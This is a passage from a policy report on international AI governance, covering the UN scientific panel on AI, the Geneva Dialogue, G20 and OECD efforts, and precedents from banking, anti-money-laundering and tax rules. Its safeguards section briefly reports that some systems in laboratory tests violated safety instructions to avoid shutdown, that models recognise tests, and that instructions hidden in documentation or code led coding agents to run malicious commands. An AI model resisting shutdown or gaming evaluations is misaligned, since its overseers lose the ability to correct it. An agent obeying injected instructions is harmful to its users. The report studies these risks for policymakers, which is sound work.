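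The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members. The appointments passed 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote. The Associated Press reported in The Republic that American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, whom it accused of close links to Russian state institutions, including a management job at a state-owned bank.

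The United States lost the vote, but two Americans and two Chinese researchers are among the panel's 40 members. Members serve as individuals, so governments cannot recall them. A government can still pressure scientists it employs. In February 2025 the United States stopped its officials from attending a meeting of the IPCC, the climate science panel.

The AI panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its task is to review existing research, so it ran no experiments. The members alone decided what went into the text, and governments had no vote on it. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members reached a broad consensus, and none had to endorse every point.

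Funding is a weakness because the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to find staff within existing resources and invited voluntary donations for the rest. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, supported the first report. Officials from the ITU, UNESCO and other UN bodies worked on it as rapporteurs. Three editors from the UN University answered to the panel on content, to protect its independence.

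### What the panel found about safeguards

The panel's main warning is that safeguards are falling behind what AI systems can do. AI agents plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, and nobody can guarantee scientifically that they will follow their instructions. Researchers have recorded cases where agents did not. In laboratory tests, some systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

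The panel was equally concerned that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mainly see the data companies choose to share. Some developers now hold back models that cross a risk threshold, but each defines its own threshold and no outsider verifies it. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), other people can remove its safeguards. Some safeguards fail even without such tampering. Attackers who hid instructions in documentation or code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

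Bengio and his colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who wait for firm evidence may get it too late to act on it, and those who act early may choose badly. The Assembly told the panel to be useful to policymakers without prescribing policy, so the panel's members describe the dilemma and leave the choice to governments. The Assembly also excluded military matters from the panel's work, so the panel cannot assess autonomous weapons.

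These findings deserve some weight, but they are less independent than they look. For the evidence dilemma, and for the claim that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, the panel cites the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. A government that reads both reports is therefore partly reading the same assessment twice. The speed of the work also led to an inconsistency. The executive summary compares the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945, but a later section uses 1940 as the baseline for the same statistic. Outside review would probably have caught this, but the panel plans to consult outside experts more widely only for its later reports. Secretary-General António Guterres fairly called the report a "downpayment" in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

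### The Geneva Dialogue

The panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly had created the Dialogue in the same resolution, as a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and civil society. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives attendance as delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The meeting reached governments that other forums had left out. Guterres said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

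The Dialogue adopted no rules, and the Assembly had not designed it to. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of the discussion. They found that views converged on narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating more. According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, Guterres proposed safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities. The governments did not settle which uses of AI the red lines should rule out, or which test results should stop a company from releasing a model.

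Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the Dialogue's work on safe and secure AI. Two months later, they wrote in Fortune that the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who negotiate over them work separately, with no structured way to talk to each other (Finlay, 2026, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*). They want a formal channel between the two groups before the next Dialogue, and a trust fund like the IPCC's to pay for poorer countries to attend.

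The panel has to present its first full report at that next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue's co-chairs will then consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement on digital technology, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly can also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue on their present terms. The panel therefore has one full report, and perhaps a few short briefs, to persuade governments of its value before they consider its future.

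### Who approves the text

Most proposals for an AI panel start from the IPCC, which has a long and demanding approval procedure. Experts and governments review its drafts, and they made more than 78,000 comments on the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change. Government delegates then spent two weeks going through the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present to reject changes that contradicted the evidence. Approval came almost four years after governments agreed on the report's outline in September 2017. Since the 1990s, a complete cycle, which includes separate reports on impacts and on cutting emissions, has taken between five and eight years.

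On the same timetable, an AI report outlined in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, would have appeared in August 2026.

Governments that accept this delay get a text they have all approved. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped start the negotiations that produced the UN climate convention two years later, and delegates at climate talks now seldom dispute the basic science. But approval does not guarantee continued support. In December 2018, two months after governments approved a report on warming of 1.5°C, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" it. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC.

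The procedure can also weaken a report. In 2014, government delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from an IPCC summary, because the groupings could have affected talks on who should cut emissions. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Under the same procedure, delegates would probably have removed several findings in the AI panel's preliminary report, including one from a study of 37 countries that language models rate countries with tight media control more favourably. Even without government delegates present, the panel worded some passages carefully. It described robocalls that used a cloned voice of "a sitting Head of State" to discourage voting, but did not name the president or the country.

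The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, shows that scientists can produce an assessment for governments outside the UN. For the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), thirty nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel. About 100 experts contributed, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The secretariat sits in the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The UK government published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. A short update on reasoning models appeared that October and a second full edition in February 2026, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *International AI Safety Report*. The United States backed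 the first edition but not the second.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Scientists elected by governments, from nominations | The Secretary-General recommends and the Assembly appoints | The chair picks writers; governments nominate advisers |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The 40 members | The chair and writers |
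| Time per report | Five to eight years for a full cycle | Three months for the first; yearly from 2027 | About a year, with short updates between |
| Subject | Climate change | Benefits and risks of all non-military AI | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Main strength | Governments have accepted the wording | Almost any country can claim a share in it | Speed and a narrow focus |

The UN panel has the IPCC's worldwide membership but not its line-by-line approval procedure. This is probably better for AI, because line-by-line approval would let the United States, which objects to the panel's existence, hold up each sentence. Without that approval, however, any government can dismiss the findings as the opinion of 40 people.

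*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argued for roughly this arrangement of two overlapping assessments before the UN panel existed. It recommended that the UN lead a broad study and that a separate group, led by independent scientists, keep producing yearly assessments of advanced AI. The broad panel gives a minister in a country with no AI industry information about AI's effects on health, schools and languages. The narrower report can go into more depth on loss of control and dangerous capabilities. The division works less well when the same person chairs both and the panel borrows the other report's conclusions, because governments then lose the benefit of a second opinion.

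### Keeping pace without seeing the newest models

Even a yearly report has trouble keeping up with AI progress. The panel cites research finding that the length of software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, systems could handle tasks three to eight times as long by the next annual report. On CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The panel warned that some of its figures on AI research skills were already out of date and told readers to treat them as a minimum.

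Other findings stay useful for longer. Companies were designing the tests for their own models in 2024, for example, and were still doing so in 2026. An annual report should therefore describe slow-moving problems, such as who checks safety claims and which countries lack testing staff, and leave capabilities to shorter papers. The panel can issue thematic briefs whenever it sees a need, and it published one on building AI capacity the day before the Bridgetown summit in November.

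The lack of access is harder to fix. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, limited access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The panel wrote two pages about Mythos in its report, relying for details mainly on Anthropic's publications and an account from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which had used the model to find bugs. Only the developer and the testers it admits can examine an unreleased model, and neither the panel nor the Assembly can require a company to hand over a model or its test results.

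Without inside access, the panel can still compare what companies have published, check whether a test measures what its designers claim, and list the questions that no published evidence answers. It cannot say whether a particular unreleased model is safe without results from the AI safety institutes, some of which test models before release. Companies might allow an institute to pass on a summary, but they would have reasons to keep details from a panel of 40 people from rival countries, including a Russian member whom Ukraine has accused of links to the Russian state. The panel's wide membership makes it acceptable to most governments but also makes it a poor place to share secrets.

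### The Bridgetown summit

Few governments could do much with a confidential test result. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The gap is widest in the poorest countries. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, quoted a World Bank figure that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

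Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The organisers expected about 150 people, in person or online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, industry leaders, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the scientific panel. They also expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, sent video messages. The organisers left military AI off the agenda and avoided a dispute over wording by planning no negotiated text.

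Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. According to allAfrica, he wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Gill stressed that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. A voluntary framework mostly requires governments to coordinate, and the General Assembly could adopt one by majority even if the United States, which opposes global rules, voted against it. But independent oversight needs the cooperation of the companies that build the models and of the governments with authority over them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press for the framework in 2027.

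Small states had their own demands. Mottley argued that when a country buys an AI service, the terms of sale should include the right to cut it off in an emergency. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, welcomed the summit's attention to a call by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister for control of frontier models. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call.

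The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed that countries share regional pools of graphics processing units (the chips that run most AI). Neither Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) nor allAfrica's account from the UN's news service mentions a sum of money for either proposal.

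Guterres had already proposed a global fund for AI capacity, and in New Delhi in February 2026 he announced a target of 3 billion dollars for it. That is about 0.4% of the 770 billion dollars in capital spending that the panel's preliminary report projects for five American technology companies in 2026. The fund was still a proposal at Bridgetown.

### Training officials and building local capacity

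Most countries need more basic help than the ability to test frontier models for dangerous skills. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and the companies that build them seldom test for local conditions. The panel gives an example from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A machine translation of "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" came out as "You have been given intravenous insecticides". A health ministry with a few trained staff and native speakers could find such errors without access to model weights or company secrets. The panel's November brief recommended this kind of testing.

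UN agencies have long experience with training, and the ITU's work on computer security is the closest comparison to technical help on AI safety. ITU staff first assess whether a country is ready for a national incident response team, then help the government design the team, install the tools and train the people who will run it. The ITU has assessed about 80 countries and has helped set up or improve teams in roughly 20. The second number is smaller because an assessment takes only a short visit and a report, while a team needs salaries and equipment every year after the trainers leave, and a poor government may have no budget for them.

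In 2025 the ITU launched the AI Skills Coalition, a group of companies, universities and public bodies that offers courses, many of them online. It aimed to train 10,000 people in its first year. UNESCO has helped dozens of governments review their laws, skills and infrastructure for AI. A review typically ends with a national report and recommendations, which the government may or may not carry out. Both programmes reach many countries at low cost, and neither needs the consent of the United States or China.

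The number of people trained or reviews finished is weak evidence of capacity, however. The panel similarly criticizes the usual measures for counting investments, courses and institutions without measuring whether people can use what they have learned. A better test would be whether, a year later, a ministry can find an unsafe AI answer in its own language and get the supplier to fix it. The ITU and UNESCO have the contacts and mandate to teach this, and national safety institutes have people who know how to test models. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution encouraged UN agencies to expand such work within their existing resources, which leaves most of the cost to donors.

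## Shared principles and peer review of national policy

Trained officials can find unsafe AI systems, but someone with authority has to make suppliers fix them. Governments often start from principles they have agreed with one another, but it takes several steps for these to affect what companies do. Officials draft a text, leaders endorse it, and each government then writes the principles into its own laws or policies and reports to the others on what it has done. In the most developed systems, officials from other countries check those reports against an agreed standard, a practice called peer review, and the members put pressure on any country that has fallen behind.

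Governments have taken all of these steps against money laundering, mainly through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). On AI, they have drafted and endorsed a text but only partly completed the steps on national policy and reporting.

| Step | Money laundering | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Draft text | FATF published 40 recommendations in 1990 and has revised them since | The OECD agreed five principles and five policy recommendations in 2019 |
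| Leaders' endorsement | G7 leaders founded FATF in 1989, and G20 leaders back its work | G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's in 2019 |
| National policy | More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the recommendations | Uneven: the EU has a binding law, while many countries have only strategies and guidance |
| Reporting | Each country sends detailed answers before its evaluation | Governments add policies to a shared database, and some companies file voluntary reports |
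| Peer review | Assessors from other countries visit and publish ratings | None |
| Pressure on laggards | A public list of countries under increased monitoring | None |

### How the OECD's principles reached the G20

The OECD drafted its AI principles in about a year. Its digital policy committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society then met four times, and ministers adopted the text on 22 May 2019, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Under the five principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and the rule of law, be open to scrutiny, work safely, and have someone accountable for it. Under the five recommendations, governments should invest in research, support an AI industry, keep their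 rules compatible with those of other countries, train workers and cooperate internationally.

On safety, the members agreed that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" risks in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. They did not define "unreasonable", which made the principle easy to accept but would make it hard for an outsider to prove that a country had broken it.

In June 2019 the G20 trade and digital ministers attached principles drawn from the OECD text to their own statement and described them as non-binding. G20 leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka later that month. China and Russia, which do not belong to the OECD, accepted nearly the same wording, as did the United States under Donald Trump's first administration. The OECD's smaller and more like-minded membership drafted the text, and the G20 then brought in rivals China and Russia. No other route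 has put all three governments behind a common text on AI so easily, though it committed them to little.

Saudi Arabia is one of 10 countries outside the OECD that have also signed up to its recommendation directly, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*, but China is not.

The OECD has since updated its version, revising the definition of an AI system in November 2023 to cover generative AI. In May 2024 its members added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. EU lawmakers used almost the same definition in the AI Act, which is good evidence that a text with no legal force can shape binding law. The G20 has not updated its annex since 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

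Governments have done less to report on themselves. In 2020 the G20's digital ministers collected examples of national policies that advanced the principles, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI*. Governments that choose their own examples will rarely include failures. The OECD runs a similar database, where countries can enter and update their own AI policies. Its 2024 review concluded that the countries signed up to the recommendation were implementing it, but the committee responsible for the review is made up of those countries' officials. In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published an index of national AI capabilities and of progress on the recommendation. The index makes countries easier to compare, but it does not require ministers to explain to foreign examiners why a law is not enforced.

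### What companies tell the OECD

The G7 has gone further with companies than the OECD has with governments. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their 2023 summit in Hiroshima, and it led to a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In March 2024, G7 ministers in Trento committed to monitoring how companies applied the code and asked the OECD to help. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations from 10 countries, according to the UK government (2024), and launched it in February 2025. A second version followed on 28 May 2026.

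The first version of the OECD's reporting framework had 39 questions in seven sections, ranging from how a company finds risks to how it labels AI-generated content. In the second, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, companies tick boxes for many questions and then explain their answers in their own words. They state whether outsiders attack their systems to look for weaknesses and whether a national AI safety institute takes part. They describe who can approve a release and what evidence that person needs. They also explain how they decide when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", a word that governments left undefined in 2019 and the OECD now leaves companies to define.

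By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 since 2 October 2026. Ten of the 35 came from France, eight from Japan and seven from the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school have reported in both rounds, and a Paris transport operator joined in the second. Neither Meta nor xAI is named, although the list leaves one American filer's name blank. Chinese companies cannot take part because participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or one of its AI partnerships, or that has signed up to the AI recommendation.

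When the OECD (2026) launched the second version, it named 55 organisations that had pledged to use it. Six months later it had published reports under it from about 20 of them, with none from Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank or Capgemini. Companies are supposed to report every year, but nine of the 25 first-round filers, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without a new published report. The OECD may delist companies for this, but the nine companies' old reports were still on its website.

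OECD staff check that a company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied links that work. They do not check whether the answers are true, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD may delist a company that gave false information, but someone else would have to discover it first.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the fullest outside study, examined the first 24 reports and surveyed 110 people who work on AI. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", and companies could answer them without saying how. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some large model developers, which have the most to report, mainly referred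 readers to policies they had already published.

According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants said that writing the reports had clarified roles inside their companies and got technical, legal and executive staff talking to one another. The same participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because it could punish honesty. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admitted a failed safeguard would score below one that hid it. But if nobody may compare the reports, reporting gives companies little incentive to be careful.

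The tick boxes in the second version make comparison easier, but the OECD's questionnaire still does not require companies to link each measure to a particular risk. *Unmitigated?* (2026) identified this gap and found a similar one in its survey of the world's 100 largest companies, 71 of which publicly reported measures against AI risks but rarely said which risk a measure addressed. One question in the OECD's questionnaire invites companies to give examples of dangerous uses, but they may skip that part. A reader can therefore learn that a company hires outside testers without learning whether the testers checked if its AI could help with biological weapons.

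### The Carolina Principles

The G20 returned to AI in September 2026, with the United States as host. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that a White House official said before the meeting that Washington would ask members not to create new bodies to govern AI. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety. Unusually for a meeting of governments, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were to attend in person and Elon Musk by video.

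On 2 September, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, ministers agreed on the *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026), which covers innovation policy, AI in public services, workforce skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. They asked each government to write its own rules and "preserve national sovereignty" over new technologies, though members could still take part in international talks. The statement does not mention new AI bodies. The United States did not need an explicit promise that none would be created, because the G20 decides by consensus and cannot create a body that the United States opposes.

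The ministers also endorsed the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), a list of 24 aims that cover a technology from research to market to everyday use. Governments aim to fund basic research, let companies test products under relaxed rules and supervision, and apply existing laws before writing new ones. They also aim to weigh the harm of adopting a technology late. For example, patients suffer when a hospital waits a year for a good diagnostic tool. Adopting a bad tool too early also does harm, but the ministers included no aim to address this and mentioned risk only in general terms.

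The ministers made no agreement on sharing information about AI incidents, testing models for dangerous abilities or monitoring compute. The word "safety" appears once in their statement, in a passage about comparing test data between trading partners. It does not appear in the Carolina Principles. When the ministers wrote about evaluating AI, they meant checking whether a public-sector pilot project had worked. They mentioned computing power only as something that governments and researchers need.

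But the ministers did agree to a kind of early warning for supply disruptions elsewhere in the statement. They want to voluntarily share non-sensitive data on the world's production capacity so that they can spot disruptions in real time. This plan already includes most of what governments would need to accept in order to share reports of AI incidents, including voluntary reporting and limits on confidential data.

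The year before, under South Africa, a G20 task force on AI had put more weight on risk. Its members noted the importance of "mitigating risks" and wanted a "safe, secure, trustworthy" global AI landscape, according to the G20 AI Task Force's *Chair's Statement* (2025). They also affirmed that each jurisdiction may regulate AI as it sees fit, so the sovereignty language of 2026 had a precedent. However, the host issues a chair's statement, and the other members do not have to approve it line by line. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said of the Chapel Hill text that "achieving consensus in the G20 is no small feat" (U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026)). He was right that this is difficult, but consensus is easier to reach when ministers ask little of each other.

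China joined the consensus in Chapel Hill. That same week, G20 finance ministers met in Asheville, also in North Carolina, where China declined to join several paragraphs on trade disruptions, global imbalances, surveillance by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and government debt, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards*. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reported the same split. Since China was willing to dissent publicly in Asheville, it probably had no serious objection to the AI text. National control over technology suits both Beijing and Washington, which helps explain why they could agree and why the agreement does so little for safety.

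The finance ministers did discuss AI risk. They supported sharing information between governments and companies to disrupt AI-enabled fraud, and the chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) told them that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The innovation ministers have no equivalent official who reports problems to them.

### Bank rules after 2008

G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009 in response to the financial crisis. They built it from an older, weaker forum and gave it a small permanent staff in Basel, Switzerland. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators founded in 1974, wrote the new bank rules, known as Basel III, which no treaty requires anyone to follow.

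The central rule sets how much common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, a bank must have. The old minimum was 2% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Basel III raised it to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%, so a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs $7 billion of equity instead of $2 billion. The world's largest banks, about 30 of them, need up to 3.5 percentage points more. The FSB publishes their names every year.

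The Basel Committee then graded its members' laws. In December 2014 it rated the United States "largely compliant" and the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU kept some of the exemptions behind its grade, so publicity alone was not enough to remove them all. Even so, average common equity at large international banks rose from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% in 2023.

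Banks had their own reasons to comply. They borrow from each other and from investors every day, and lenders charge more to a bank that looks weak. Regulators can also restrict a foreign bank whose home country has lax rules. Countries followed the agreement less closely as the crisis receded. The United States missed the January 2023 start date for the last part of the package, and the EU postponed its rules on trading risk, partly to spare its banks a cost that American banks did not face.

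### Money laundering and the grey list

FATF has the most demanding peer review of the three precedents. Experts from other countries read a country's laws, visit for two or three weeks and interview police, bankers and prosecutors. They rate the country on each of the 40 recommendations and on 11 outcomes, such as whether courts convict money launderers. FATF introduced the outcomes in 2013 because some countries had good laws but did not use them. A country with poor results gets time to improve. If it does not, FATF may put it on a public list of countries under increased monitoring, usually called the grey list, with an action plan and deadlines.

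South Africa went through the whole process. Its evaluation, published in October 2021, found serious weaknesses. The government changed several laws in 2022, but not enough to avoid the grey list, and FATF added the country in February 2023. South Africa then had to complete 22 agreed actions. FATF removed it in October 2025, leaving 20 countries on the list. Turkey, another G20 member, was on the list from 2021 to 2024.

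FATF cannot fine anyone. Much of the penalty for being listed comes from foreign banks, which have to check customers from a listed country more carefully and may decide that the business is not worth the trouble. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that a listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. That is probably at the upper end of what is plausible, because countries about to be listed often have other problems that frighten investors, and other researchers have found smaller effects. But finance ministers clearly act as if the list matters.

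The most powerful countries have less to fear from FATF's lists. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for its ability to identify the real owners of companies, but it was never close to being put on the grey list. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025. FATF suspended Russia in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but its members have never agreed to put Russia on either the grey list or the harsher black list.

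### The minimum tax

Countries used to compete for multinational companies by cutting taxes, the kind of prisoner's dilemma described earlier. In October 2021, in negotiations run by the OECD, more than 130 countries agreed that companies with annual revenue of at least 750 million euros should pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate. To deal with cheating, the agreement allows other countries to collect the tax that a cheating country gives up.

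Suppose a company's subsidiary earns 100 million euros in a low-tax country and pays 5% there, or 5 million, when the minimum is 15 million. The low-tax country can collect the missing 10 million itself. If it does not, the country where the parent company has its headquarters can. If that country does not either, other countries where the group does business can collect the money through their own taxes. The company pays about 15 million in every case, so the low-tax country attracts no investment by keeping its rate low and loses 10 million in revenue. It does better to raise its rate. The actual rules are slightly more complex because they first deduct an allowance for staff and buildings. Around 50 countries have passed laws to apply the minimum, including Ireland, which had been the best-known holdout.

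Congress never adopted the global minimum tax rules, though American companies were the largest group they would have affected. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. That June, G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the two rules that let other countries collect any shortfall below the minimum, and Congress dropped the proposed tax increase. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. American groups still have to pay any minimum tax that a host country charges on profits earned there, so the agreement has survived, but with a large exemption.

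### What made the rules bite

| | Bank capital | Money laundering | Minimum tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | FSB and Basel Committee, in Basel | FATF, in Paris | OECD, in Paris |
| Yardstick | Equity of at least 7% of risk-weighted assets | 40 recommendations and 11 outcomes | A 15% rate |
| What a laggard loses | Cheap borrowing and easy access to foreign markets | Foreign investment and easy payments | Tax revenue, which another country collects |
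| Where the United States stood apart | Late with the final rules | Poor rating on company ownership but no listing | Exempt from two of the main rules |

In each case, someone outside the offending country had the means and a reason to penalize it. Lenders protect themselves from weak banks, compliance officers protect their employers from fines, and tax authorities want revenue. G20 leaders gave the work authority and deadlines but did not have to punish anyone, which they do badly. Permanent staff kept the standards current and the review visits on schedule.

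The OECD has some of the staff needed to review AI policy. AI has no standard as clear as 7% or 15%, because "unreasonable" risk has no number attached. The hardest part to supply is an outsider with a reason to act. A bank that lends to a weak bank may lose its money, but a company that buys a model capable of helping a terrorist may lose nothing, since the victims are other people. Customers have a reason to act on only some AI risks. A business will care about security if an attacker can hijack its coding agent, and it may pay for a safer product. It has much less reason to care about biological weapons or loss of control, the risks on which governments most need an agreement.

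As customers, governments could put some pressure on companies. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the 57 countries in the "friends" group of the Hiroshima process could count a good report in a company's favour when they buy or fund AI. A ministry could do that next year without a treaty. It would work better if someone checked the report first, and better still if several large buyers asked for the same evidence.

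### A peer review for AI policy

The OECD already has a model for reviewing governments. Under its 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials, experts from two member countries examine a third, visit it and draft a public report. The country under review can dispute the findings but cannot block them. The participating countries include the United States and most of the other large exporters, though not China.

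A first review of AI policy might examine one commitment, the 2024 addition to the OECD AI Principles that people should be able to shut down a harmful system. The examiners would ask which authority can order a company to withdraw a model, how long the order would take, and whether anyone has rehearsed it. They would put the same questions to a hospital regulator and the company's own safety team, publish the answers, and return two years later. The review would not require access to model weights or trade secrets, and interested members could fund it as one of the OECD's optional programmes.

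Examiners can find that a country has no power to stop a dangerous model, but even a country with that power may have dangerous models its regulators don't know about. An American administration opposed to "any form of robust regulation" is unlikely to volunteer, and without the United States the reviews would miss the companies that matter most. The reviews would not cover China unless it signed up to the recommendation or the G20 adopted them. They could still do a lot of good in countries that use foreign AI but build little of their own, because those countries' laws decide how their hospitals, banks and police use it.

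### The 2026 summit and Britain's turn in 2027

As of 5 December 2026, the leaders' summit that should take up the Chapel Hill texts was due on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami that belongs to the president's family (Ceballos (2026), in *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*). The leaders' representatives were discussing a draft declaration in Washington in early October, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026). The cover of the summit's magazine, Global Governance Media's *G20 USA* (2026), includes support for "super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone" among its themes. Xi Jinping's contribution to the magazine is titled "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance".

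Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a worldwide agreement on AI. In September he told reporters that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of its AI Security Institute, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Politico. He said that warnings from people who know the field had prompted a rethink, but that he did not want to be a "doom-monger". Burnham has not set out what the agreement would contain.

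There are good reasons for doubt. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House paper, Krasodomski (2026) thinks that Britain could lead on guardrails against loss of control, but only with the United States and China on board. Trump has called warnings about existential risk from AI a "HOAX" and has just spent a year asking the G20 not to build anything. Britain's record as a neutral party is also mixed. It persuaded both countries to sign the declaration at its 2023 AI summit, but in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement, which China did sign.

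Britain also has little time, since its presidency lasts only a year. But South Korea, which hosted an AI safety summit in Seoul in 2024, is due to take over in 2028, so the two hosts could plan over two years. They would do best to copy 2009, when leaders agreed a short mandate and left the details to people who would still be working on it after the summit. For AI, that could mean asking the OECD to review the policies of countries that volunteer and report back in 2028. Washington could allow this request without joining the reviews or accepting a new body, and Beijing could send observers.

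## Technical standards

Nobody has quantified the "unreasonable" risk that the OECD's AI principles warn against, so a regulator who wants to apply them needs something more exact. In other industries, engineers meet this need by writing technical standards. For example, a law may require lifts to be safe, and engineers then publish a standard that specifies how strong the cable must be and how to test it. The main international bodies that write AI standards are ISO/IEC, through a joint committee called SC 42, and the ITU.

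### From proposal to use

SC 42's members are national standards bodies, one per country. China's is a government agency, while the American one is a private non-profit organisation. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating members, which take part in its votes, and 26 observers, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief. It had published 31 AI standards and was working on 35 more. Under the current rules of ISO/IEC (2026), a proposal becomes a standard in six stages:

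| Stage | What happens | Time allowed | What it takes to pass |
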